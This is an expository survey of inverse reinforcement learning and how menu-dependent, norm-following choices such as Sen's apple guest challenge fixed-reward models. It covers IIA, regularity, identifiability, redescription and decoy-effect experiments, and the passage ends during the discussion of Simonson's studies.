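# Inverse reinforcement learning when choices follow norms and depend on the options available

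## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer from choices, and what does it assume?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Economists have long done something similar under the name of revealed preference. Engineers use the method because for many tasks, such as clearing a table or driving politely, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences as the largest published real-world application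 that they know of. The model has 360 million parameters and uses data from 110 million trips.

The standard methods assume that one fixed reward underlies every choice, but people do not always choose that way. They follow rules about what they may take, and such a rule often depends on what else is available. A third option can also change a person's choice between two others even when no rule is involved. The menu is the set of options available to a chooser on a given occasion. Choice is menu-dependent when the ranking of two options, inferred from choices, changes with what else is on the menu. Whether menu dependence matters to a method depends on the method's exact assumptions.

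### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set A(s) of actions available in each state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. "Markov" means that earlier history affects the next state and the reward only through the current state. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for picking an action in each state.

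A walker at a junction wants to reach a town. The hill road takes one step, which has a reward of −3 because of the effort. The valley road takes two steps, with a halfway house between them, and each step has a reward of −1. The walker receives a reward of 10 on the step after the one that reaches town. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the hill road is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 and the valley road is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.2, so the best policy takes the valley road. With γ = 0.8, the hill road is better, at 5 compared with 4.6. The standard symbol for the long-run value of taking action a in state s is Q(s, a), which equals the action's own reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

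This formalism already includes the menu as A(s), but the reward r(s, a) does not take the other members of A(s) as an input. A modeller can include the menu in the state, so that the same dish counts as a different option on each menu. The model can then fit any menu-dependent choice, but nothing learned from one menu carries over to another.

### From behaviour to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its first full treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assume that the demonstrator (the person or agent whose choices we observe) acts optimally, and that the learner (the algorithm) knows everything about the decision process except the reward. A reward explains the behaviour if, in every state, the demonstrator's action has a Q at least as high as that of every alternative.

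Suppose the learner sees the walker take the valley and knows that γ = 0.9, but does not know the hill's penalty h, the valley's penalty per step v, or the prize g. If the walker acts optimally, the learner can infer only that h ≥ 1.9v + 0.09g. Many values satisfy this inequality, including h = v = g = 0, which makes every route optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue. Among all rewards that make the observed policy optimal, they chose one that separates it as far as possible from the alternatives, which they could find by linear programming.

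Strict optimality copes badly with real people, who take the valley on Monday and the hill on Tuesday. Rawat and Rust report the objection that Brian Ziebart and colleagues raised in 2010: margin methods treat the demonstration as a clear winner under one reward, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir had already replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over rewards. That requires a model in which better options are likelier but not certain, and the usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice:

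P(c | C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ on the menu C.

The rationality parameter β determines how strongly choices depend on reward. At β = 0, the chooser picks at random. As β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the formula reduces to inequalities like Ng and Russell's.

The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, making the probability of a reward after a choice proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under that reward. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely at the start. One gives option A a value of 1 and option B a value of 0, and the other swaps these values. With β = 1, seeing the demonstrator pick A from {A, B} raises the probability of the reward that favours A from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second pick of A raises it to 0.88. With β = 3, a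 single pick raises it to 0.95. How much the learner infers from one choice therefore depends heavily on β, whose value somebody usually has to assume.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed this formula as a general framework for learning from people. They treat each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a menu, and a "grounding function" translates each option into something the robot could do. When a person compares two robot trajectories, the menu is those two trajectories. When a person gives a demonstration, the menu is every trajectory they could have shown. With an off switch, the menu is pressing it or leaving it alone. Pressing it translates to the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone translates to the path the robot was about to complete, so a press is evidence that stopping was better. Jeon and colleagues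 warn that nobody observes an implicit menu, and that a learner that assumes the wrong one may also infer the wrong reward.

For choices that unfold over time, Q(s, a) replaces r(c). Economists had already reached the same formula in a different way, through "dynamic discrete choice" models. In these models, the chooser always takes the best action, but each action's value includes a random shock that the chooser sees and the researcher does not. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. Rawat and Rust describe Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method, which is widely used in machine learning, as nearly isomorphic to these models. Economists attribute the variation in behaviour to reasons missing from the data, while Ramachandran and Amir's method treats it as error.

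### What the formula implies about menus

Divide the probability of A by the probability of B and the sum over the menu cancels. What remains is exp(β(r(A) − r(B))), in which the rest of the menu does not appear. With r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and β = 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 everywhere:

| Menu | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 73.1% | 26.9% | – | 2.72 |
| A, B and C with r(C) = 1 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | 2.72 |
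| A, B and C with r(C) = 2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 2.72 |

This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in the psychologist Duncan Luce's sense, meaning that the odds between two options are the same in every menu that contains both. It already looks doubtful in the second row. If C is just another copy of A, we would expect C to take its share from A, but B loses more than two fifths of its own share.

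Luce's choice axiom of 1959 states the idea a little differently, requiring that the probability of choosing A from a large menu equal the probability of choosing something from a smaller menu inside it containing A, times the probability of choosing A from that smaller menu alone. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) explains that the axiom is equivalent to constant odds. It also presents Luce's representation theorem, by which any choice probabilities that are all positive and obey the axiom fit the Boltzmann formula for some assignment of rewards. So for one-off choices, a learner that gives each option its own free reward assumes only IIA and positive probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists obedience to IIA among the Boltzmann model's appealing properties, then argues that noisy rationality is too thin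 an account of how people choose.

Luce's condition shares its name with Kenneth Arrow's condition in voting theory, which concerns how a group builds one ranking out of many: the group's ranking of A against B may depend only on how each member ranks A against B. Arrow's condition compares different sets of voters' opinions, while Luce's compares different menus put to one chooser. Luce did call his axiom a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, and *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) uses Arrow's account of rational choice to make the connection precise. It shows that choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when the options with a positive probability of being chosen are the best ones under some preference and the chooser breaks ties consistently across menus. IIA below always means Luce's condition.

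Boltzmann-rational choice belongs to a wider family called random utility models, in which the chooser draws utilities for all the options from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, then takes the option with the highest draw. In the Boltzmann-rational case, each utility is a fixed reward plus independent Gumbel noise. Other members of the family break IIA. For example, someone might rank A over B over C on half of all days, and C over B over A on the other half. This person chooses A and B equally often from {A, B} but never chooses B from {A, B, C}, so adding C changes the odds of A to B from even to infinite.

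Every random utility model nonetheless obeys regularity: adding an option to a menu never raises the probability that the chooser takes an existing one. The proof is short. If A has the highest draw on a large menu, it also has the highest draw on any smaller menu that still contains it. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses the implication in reverse, to show that a model of limited attention which allows breaches of regularity cannot be a random utility model. (Regularity does not in turn guarantee a random utility model once there are four or more options.)

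Contraction consistency, which Amartya Sen labelled condition alpha, is the corresponding condition for choice without randomness. It requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. When a chooser picks a single option with certainty, regularity and contraction consistency are the same condition. Sen describes a guest who violates contraction consistency by taking an apple when the bowl holds two but declining when only one is left.

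A richer random utility model may still fit a demonstrator who breaks IIA but respects regularity, but no random utility model can fit one who breaks regularity, however elaborate its noise. Regularity can fail easily when choice has two stages. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies a chooser who first narrows the menu and then picks from the remaining options with Boltzmann-like odds. It finds that departures from utility maximisation in the first stage lead to violations of regularity for some of those odds. Suppose the first stage keeps both x and y when they are the only options, but keeps only x when z is also available. Adding z then raises the probability of choosing x to 1. Choice has this two-stage structure when a norm determines which options are permissible and the demonstrator chooses among them by taste.

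In their dynamic discrete choice version, sequential models also assume that adding any action to a state makes that state more valuable to reach. The value of reaching a state is (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summed over the actions available there. At β = 1, duplicating a state's only action raises its value by log 2, or about 0.69. A learner using this model can therefore explain a demonstrator who avoids large menus only by inferring that something on those menus, or on the way to them, is unpleasant.

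### Why infer a reward at all?

A learner that only has to copy the demonstrator can skip the reward and learn which action the demonstrator takes in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an inferred reward used for imitation does not fundamentally need to match the demonstrator's real aims, as long as it helps the copying. The match is essential when the goal is to understand someone's preferences.

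The other reason is to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little history of lower ones to learn from. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Justin Fu and colleagues reported a comparable case in robotics in 2018. A simulated four-legged "ant" trained by an imitation method failed completely once they disabled two of its legs, but an agent trained on a reward inferred by their method developed a new way of crawling.

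New conditions often mean a new menu, where assuming a fixed reward can lead to wrong forecasts. The Boltzmann formula can match any set of positive choice frequencies from a single menu exactly, with β = 1 and r(c) equal to the logarithm of the observed frequency of c. For example, it can fit a demonstrator who chooses A, B and C with frequencies 42, 16 and 42 per cent. The fitted model then predicts a split of about 73 to 27 between A and B on the menu {A, B}, but this forecast rests entirely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If the demonstrator favours A over B only when C is present, the forecast is wrong, and no amount of further data from the three-option menu would reveal the error.

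Recent technical work has mostly loosened other assumptions. Rawat and Rust's survey covers methods that replace hand-picked features with neural networks and methods that need no explicit model of how states change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides valid confidence intervals while allowing the reward to be almost any function of state and action. One quantity it estimates is how well an agent would do after re-optimising over a smaller menu of actions. The method keeps the Boltzmann choice rule and uses the same reward for the smaller menu.

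### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the model of choice is right, the data do not single out one reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the ambiguity for Boltzmann-like policies. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

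produces the observed policy π, and v is the value function that goes with it. A count of unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions a reward has nk entries, but a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n entries free.

The walker example shows how this can lead to a wrong prediction. The learner could infer rewards of −5.5 for the first step on the valley road and +4 for the second, instead of the true −1 and −1. The valley road would still be worth −5.5 + 0.9 × (4 + 9) = 6.2, against 6 for the hill, so the predicted behaviour would be identical. If a new bridge then carried the valley road straight from the junction to the town, the walker would take the valley, which is worth 8 under the true reward, but the learner would predict the hill because the valley is worth only 3.5 under the inferred reward.

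This ambiguity differs from misspecification, which is a mismatch between how the demonstrator chooses and how the learner assumes the demonstrator chooses. The ambiguity is worse when the learner must also infer how irrational the demonstrator is. One known remedy for the ordinary ambiguity is to fix the reward of a reference action in each state. For example, a reader who gives up on a serial novel plausibly receives zero reward from then on. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference value still fits the data perfectly but can make the predictions wrong. Some questions can be answered without a unique reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that using the logarithm of the policy as a stand-in reward gives correct differences in value between policies in the environment that generated the data.

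The remedy most relevant to menus is to observe behaviour under the same reward in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in their transitions or discount rates, then either the two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward is consistent with both. They assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. If a demonstrator's ranking of two options depends on the menu, there may be no single reward that fits observations from two menus.

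## Can any fixed ranking lie behind choices that follow a norm?

Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes an apple when two are left but, out of good manners, takes nothing when only one is left. No single reward fits both choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

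Suppose that a fixed utility u lies behind both of the guest's choices. Then:

- From {nothing, apple} the guest takes nothing, so u(nothing) > u(apple).
- From {nothing, apple, second apple} the guest takes the apple, so u(apple) ≥ u(nothing).

These two lines contradict each other. The contradiction remains if the guest takes the second apple instead, because the guest would leave that apple too if it were the last one.

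Adding noise doesn't help either. Suppose the guest leaves a lone apple 95% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of taking nothing rather than a given apple are then 19 to 1 on every menu, so the guest should leave both of two apples 19 times out of 21, or about 90% of the time. If the guest instead nearly always takes one of the two, without caring which, the probability of taking a given apple rises from 5% to almost 50% when a second apple is added. That violates regularity, so no random utility model can fit it.

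A fixed ranking can explain choices that follow many norms. A guest who never eats meat, for example, chooses as if meat had the same very low utility on every menu. This kind of explanation can fail when a norm permits an option on one menu and forbids it on another.

### When the chooser learns something from the menu

A change of menu can also reverse a choice by giving the chooser new information. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A waiter offers a customer steak or fish, and the customer orders fish. The waiter then comes back and says the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. The customer wants steak only if the restaurant is good, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

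In Sen's example, a visitor accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain how a fixed ranking can produce this behaviour. They separate what the visitor picks from what the visitor ends up with. Someone who picks tea may end up drinking it in a house where people use cocaine or in a house where nobody does. The visitor ranks tea in a drug-free house first, staying at home second, and tea in a house where people use cocaine third.

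Suppose tea with an acquaintance who doesn't use cocaine is worth 4, staying at home is worth 0, and tea with an acquaintance who does use it is worth −6. A visitor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the acquaintance uses cocaine accepts an invitation to tea, because its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, that probability rises to 100%, so tea is now worth −6 and the visitor stays at home. The offer changes the visitor's beliefs but not the utility of any outcome.

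The dinner guest learns nothing about the first apple from the presence of a second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the guest's case from the visitor's by asking whether the chooser's concern can be stated without mentioning the menu. The visitor wants to avoid the company of drug users, which can be stated that way, and they call this a case of menu-dependent information. The guest wants to avoid taking the last apple, and whether an apple is the last depends on what else is in the basket, so they call this a case of menu-dependent criteria.

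The visitor and the guest should also behave differently once the added option is gone. If the acquaintance withdraws the offer of cocaine, the visitor still knows what kind of house it is and still stays at home. If somebody else eats the second apple, the guest goes back to taking nothing. A learner can therefore keep a fixed reward for the visitor if it also models the visitor's beliefs, but no change in beliefs about apples will explain the guest's behaviour.

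### Outcomes that include the act of choosing

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen added a case in which the seats stay the same and only the person choosing changes. A guest at a garden party sees which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted to sit there if the host insisted, but otherwise sits elsewhere. A learner that watched only where the guest chose to sit would infer that the guest prefers the less comfortable chair. If it then had to seat the guest, it would pick the wrong chair.

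Sen calls the final state of affairs, which here is who sits where, the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also covers the process that led to it, including who did the choosing. If the guest ends up in the best chair, the culmination outcome is the same whether the host insisted or the guest dashed across the lawn to get it. The comprehensive outcomes differ, and the guest may like the first and dread the second.

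Sen offered four explanations for such conduct. The guest may want a reputation for being considerate, which could benefit them later. The guest may think it morally wrong to grab the chair ahead of others. The guest may dislike the looks that a dash for the chair would attract, which would make the act of choosing it unpleasant. Or the guest may follow the convention for proper behaviour without thinking about ethics, reputation or embarrassment.

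All four explanations fit what happens at the party, but they differ on what the guest would do elsewhere. If the guest arrives first and can take the chair with nobody watching, there is little reputation to protect and no looks to endure, but the moral objection still applies. The explanations also need different models. Concern for reputation fits an ordinary reward with a long horizon, in which the guest gives up some comfort now for better treatment later. Embarrassment fits a reward over comprehensive outcomes. If the guest is following a moral rule or a convention, it is less clear that any reward captures the reason for the choice. Sen allowed for a person who first narrows the menu to the permissible options and then looks for the best of them.

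### Redescribing the options

A fixed ranking can be restored by ranking comprehensive outcomes. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, the two-line proof fails because its lines now refer to different options. Utilities of 0 for taking nothing, 1 for taking one of two apples and −2 for taking the last apple fit all the guest's choices. Decision theorists also use this method for choices that don't involve etiquette. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines it as a defence against Sen's examples and against the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, two patterns of choice under risk and uncertainty that conflict with expected utility theory.

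Redescription adds parameters, and the number can grow very quickly. Ten options can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different menus, and each option appears on 2⁹ = 512 of them. If the value of an option may depend on the whole menu, a learner has 10 × 512 = 5,120 utilities to estimate instead of 10. (Adding the same amount to every option on one menu changes no Boltzmann choice probability, so 4,097 of these are independent, compared with 9 for a fixed utility.) Intermediate versions are far cheaper:

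| What the utility of an option may depend on | Utilities for 10 options |
|---|---|
| The option alone | 10 |
| The option, with one shared penalty for taking the last of a kind | 11 |
| The option and whether it is the last of its kind | up to 20 |
| The option and the whole menu | 5,120 |

The bottom row shows the result of including the menu in the state. This fits any behaviour because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, no two menus then have an option in common, so no choice from one menu can conflict with a choice from another. A ranking that places whatever a person took above whatever that person left will always work. Sen himself thought that descriptions which change with the menu were hopeless as a basis for consistency between menus. Modellers also risk fitting any behaviour when they add an agent's history to the state to accommodate rules that apply over time.

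Redescription therefore needs a limit on which differences may count. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave this limit to the modeller, who must say, for each option, which menus make no relevant difference to choosing it. If no menu ever makes a difference, the result is the ordinary theory with one utility per option, but if every menu does, the theory can fit any choices. A modeller who knows the apple guest's norm would treat all baskets with at least two apples as alike and the basket with one apple as different.

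The philosopher John Broome proposed a more principled limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he turned down mountaineering to do it, but not if he turned down Rome, so he counts these as two different options. He can then rank four options from best to worst without a circle: staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering. Broome objected that if Maurice may draw any distinction he likes, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules nothing out.

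Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also considered allowing any distinction but requiring people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about the difference justifies a preference. The apple guest passes both tests, since it is reasonable for people to care about whether they are rude. Someone who liked apples only on menus with an even number of items would presumably fail both.

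Broome's limit keeps redescription from becoming empty, but applying it requires a view about what it is reasonable to care about, which choices do not supply. James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask Maurice instead. If Maurice really cares about cowardice, he should prefer staying at home with Rome as the alternative over going mountaineering. However, he can never face that choice, because anyone who stays at home instead of mountaineering has turned down mountaineering. He can report the preference, or imagine having it, but a learner that observes only his choices will never see it.

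Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a reason-based model of choice in the 2010s that limits the theory in another way. In their model, a person ranks options indirectly, by weighing the bundle of motivating properties that each one has. A property may belong to an option alone, such as being sweet, or relate it to the menu, such as being the last apple. The context can change which properties motivate the person, but not how the person weighs the bundles. The guest's behaviour then follows from two properties, "is an apple" and "is the last one", with the drawback of the second outweighing the attraction of the first. The same two properties can be used to predict choices from baskets nobody has seen the guest face, which 5,120 separate utilities cannot do. The model explains more when it needs fewer properties, but someone still has to specify them.

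Theorists disagree about whether any of this answers Sen. Bossert and Suzumura present their approach, described below, as a way for his criticism and the traditional theory of rational choice to coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that such reformulations reinforce Sen's point, because nobody can write one down without already knowing that the guest cares about manners and knowing what good manners require. If the guest's choices violate contraction consistency, the observer learns only that either the guest is choosing incoherently or the observer's description of the options omits something the guest cares about. Because a person might care about endlessly many things, Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can never be certain that the guest is choosing incoherently.

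*Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) separates two claims in Sen's paper. The first is that no formal condition of consistency is compelling without exception. The second is that such a condition is compelling only given some assumptions about the chooser's preferences. It questions the first claim but finds that a close look at Sen's examples strengthens the second. The second claim matters more for inverse reinforcement learning, because the learner's list of options already contains an assumption about what the demonstrator cares about.

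### Using several rankings

A person may also have a few rankings and use each of them on some of the menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option under at least one of them. Luce and Raiffa's customer needs two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai and colleagues note that using multiple rankings amounts to adding a state of the world to the description of the options, so it is a coarse form of redescription.

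The explanation is more convincing when it uses few rankings, but what counts as few depends on the number of options. With N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to fit any behaviour. Suppose b is an option that the person does not choose from the full set. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses another option a from some menu, the ranking with a first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu cannot be the full set, so some option x is missing. The ranking with x first and b second then makes b the best available option.

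Two rankings can therefore fit any behaviour over three options, so the two-ranking account of steak, fish and frog's legs rules out no possible choices until it covers more dishes. But Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero as the number of options, N, grows. Someone whose choices over many options fit two rankings is therefore behaving in an unusually orderly way.

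Counting rankings gives odd results for some familiar polite behaviour. Sen describes a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues show that describing this behaviour for N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up. Four slices, numbered from largest to smallest, require two rankings, for example 2-1-4-3 and 3-4-1-2, each listed from best to worst. If the plate holds slices 1, 3 and 4, the guest takes slice 3, which is the best of those three in the second ranking. These rankings fit every choice the guest makes, but neither resembles anything a person would care about. The natural explanation is that the guest likes cake and does not want to look greedy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the fewest rankings will not find this explanation, because it uses no information about what the options are. The mismatch is greater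 for a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale. This rule is simple to state, but the method needs more than 40 rankings to describe it when there are 100 possible candidates.

Kalai and colleagues also give two similar moral rules, only one of which a fixed ranking can explain. Under the first, a person does the most moral thing available unless it costs too much, in which case he does whatever is best for himself. If he can keep his money or give £10, he gives £10. If he can also give £1,000, the most moral option costs too much, so he keeps everything. Adding the third option has reversed his choice between the other two, so no fixed ranking fits. Under the second rule, he switches to self-interest only when no available option meets some standard of decency. A single ranking can represent this rule by listing all the options that meet the standard first, in moral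 order, followed by the rest in order of self-interest.

### Letting the norm remove options first

Bossert and Suzumura keep one ranking of the original options and represent the norm separately. Let C(S) be the set of options that a person is willing to choose from menu S. They represent a norm as a list N of forbidden pairs, where (S, w) is on the list if the norm forbids choosing w from S. The options that remain form the admissible set, A_N(S), and they assume that the norm always leaves at least one. The person's choices are norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is a relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that for every menu S:

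x ∈ C(S) if and only if x ∈ A_N(S) and x R y for every y ∈ A_N(S).

A chosen option must be at least as good as every option the norm permits, but it may be worse than options the norm forbids. If the list N is empty, this is the ordinary definition of choosing the best option.

In the apple example, x is taking nothing, and y and z are the two apples. The menus are S = {x, y} and T = {x, y, z}. The norm is N = {(S, y)}, so the admissible sets are A_N(S) = {x} and A_N(T) = {x, y, z}. The guest's choices are C(S) = {x} and, if either apple will do, C(T) = {y, z}. A ranking that puts the two apples level and above taking nothing fits both choices. The choice from S gives no evidence about whether the guest likes apples, because taking nothing was the only admissible option. A learner that knew the norm would therefore learn the guest's tastes only from the choice from T.

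Their Theorem 1 states exactly when such a relation exists. Say that x is revealed to be at least as good as y if the person chose x from some menu on which the norm permitted y. The theorem requires that whenever a permitted option on a menu is revealed to be at least as good as every permitted option there, the person is willing to choose it from that menu. The comparisons can come from different menus. The condition is necessary because any R that fits the choices must include all the revealed comparisons, so R would count such an option as chosen. It is also sufficient because the revealed comparisons can themselves serve as R. The relation in Theorem 1 may still contain cycles, as Maurice's preferences did. Theorem 3 gives the condition for a proper ranking by extending the same requirement to chains of revealed comparisons.

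When the norm is known, observed choices can disprove the theory, which is a strength. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that if two menus have the same admissible set, the person must make the same choice from both. Suppose a bowl holds two apples and two pears, and the guest takes an apple. The host then adds a single mango, which the norm forbids taking because it is the only one. If the guest now takes a pear, no ranking combined with this norm can explain both choices.

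However, Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given. They don't restrict where the list N comes from or what it contains, and require only that something always remains permitted. If an observer may choose N freely after seeing the behaviour, the theory becomes as empty as unlimited redescription, because the observer can declare that on each menu the norm forbids everything except what the person took. If the person always takes exactly one option, every ranking then fits, including the reverse of the person's true tastes. The parameter count is also the same. With ten options, a norm in this form has 5,120 yes-or-no entries, one for each option on each menu. A learner that must infer both the norm and the ranking therefore needs some restriction on the norms it considers.

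In "Never choose the uniquely largest" (1996), Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner used a very tight restriction, in which the ranking itself determines what the norm forbids. If one option on the menu is better than all the others, the person chooses the best of the rest. If two or more options tie for best, the person may choose any of them. The paper gives conditions that choices satisfy exactly when some transitive ranking generates them in this way. The rule reproduces the apple example, since a lone apple is uniquely best and two identical apples tie. It needs no parameters beyond the ranking.

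Bossert and Suzumura criticise this model on two counts. Baigent and Gaertner say informally that their maxim allows a guest to choose either of two equally large pieces, but their formal definition requires the set of choices to contain all the tied pieces, so the axioms do not quite capture the maxim. The more serious objection is that the rule covers few situations. Suppose the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples. Under the rule, the guest must take the orange. But if everyone else at the table prefers oranges, taking the orange is no more polite than taking the apple, so a norm about what other people might want cannot depend only on the guest's own ranking.

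Bhattacharyya and colleagues raise a different problem for Bossert and Suzumura's approach, which is that people sometimes break norms. In their example, someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years might well take the last mango at a party but still leave the last pear. They also doubt that every menu-dependent concern works by forbidding options. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator divides the gains between two parties and considers how far each will fall short of the most it could have got. If one party's best possible result becomes unavailable, the arbitrator may shift the settlement in favour of the other, even though the original settlement is still possible. It would be strange to say that a norm forbade the original settlement.

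A penalty for taking the last fruit easily accounts for the mango lover's choices. Suppose a mango is worth 5, a pear 2 and taking nothing 0, with a penalty of 3 for taking the last of a kind. The last mango is then worth 2 and the last pear −1, so the person takes the mango and leaves the pear. With a Boltzmann choice rule and β = 1, this person would still take a lone pear about 27% of the time, but would never take it under a norm that removes the option. A large enough increase in the fruit's value will also outweigh any fixed penalty, but no increase will bring back an option that the norm has removed.

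## How much do choices shift with the menu when no norm is involved?

Choices can also shift with the menu when nobody is following a norm. Psychologists call these shifts context effects, meaning systematic changes in the choice between two options caused by the other options present. In an early laboratory experiment, adding an inferior option raised the share of one of the original options by about 9 percentage points. In British supermarkets the shift was closer to 1 point, and in many experiments with pictures or real products it did not appear.

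The apple guest violates regularity because of a rule about menus. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* whether regularity also fails when people have no such rule.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose a shop sells two beers. The cheap beer costs $1.80 for a six-pack and scores 50 out of 100 in blind tastings, while the good beer costs $2.60 and scores 70. Each has half the sales. A third beer can change the balance between them in three ways:

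| Third beer | Name of the effect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Attraction | The cheap beer gains on the good beer, because it clearly beats the newcomer |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Compromise | The good beer gains on the cheap beer, because it is now the middle option |
| $2.65, quality 71 | Similarity | The cheap beer gains on the good beer, because the newcomer takes the good beer's customers |

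All three effects break IIA because they change the odds between the two original beers. The similarity effect does this even when every customer has a fixed ranking. If half the customers buy on price, and the half who buy on quality split evenly between the good beer and a new, nearly identical one, the shares go from 50–50 to 50–25–25. The odds of choosing the cheap beer over the original good one double. Neither original beer gains share, so regularity holds and a random utility model can fit the result.

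A mixture of fixed tastes explains the compromise effect less naturally. People who want a $3.40 beer would presumably have bought the $2.60 one before, so adding the $3.40 beer should reduce sales of the $2.60 beer most. A random utility model can still make the $2.60 beer gain relative to the $1.80 one, but only if some customers rank the $3.40 beer first, the $1.80 beer second and the $2.60 beer last. Even those customers can't explain a rise in the $2.60 beer's own share of sales.

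The attraction effect challenges regularity in the same way, but more directly. Almost nobody buys a beer that is worse than another at the same price, so when such a beer is added, any gain the cheap beer makes on the good beer raises its share of all sales. No random utility model allows this, including a population of people who each have a fixed ranking. If the cheap beer's share rises among otherwise similar customers, at least some of them must not be choosing by a fixed ranking.

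### The original experiments

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two numbers. The menus included a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of its rivals (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). Different groups saw the decoy in different positions, and some students chose again two weeks later without it.

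The target's share was 9.2 points higher on average with the decoy than without it. It rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and for one car it rose from 44% to 66%. At most 40 students saw a given decoy in a given position, so individual comparisons are noisy and the pattern across products is better evidence. Students chose the decoy only about 2% of the time. Among the 93 students who chose both times, however, the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues suspected that many of them had repeated their earlier choices.

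In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) found a larger attraction effect with 372 students. They chose between a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer rated 75. The cheaper beer got 31% of choices when only these two were offered, 43% when it dominated an added third beer, and 19% when the more expensive beer dominated the third.

Simonson also tested the compromise effect and found that an option's share of choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the middle option. Nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant. In one example, students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that was unavailable. When the unavailable battery made the 12-hour battery the middle option, 66% of students chose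 the 12-hour battery, compared with 40% when it did not.

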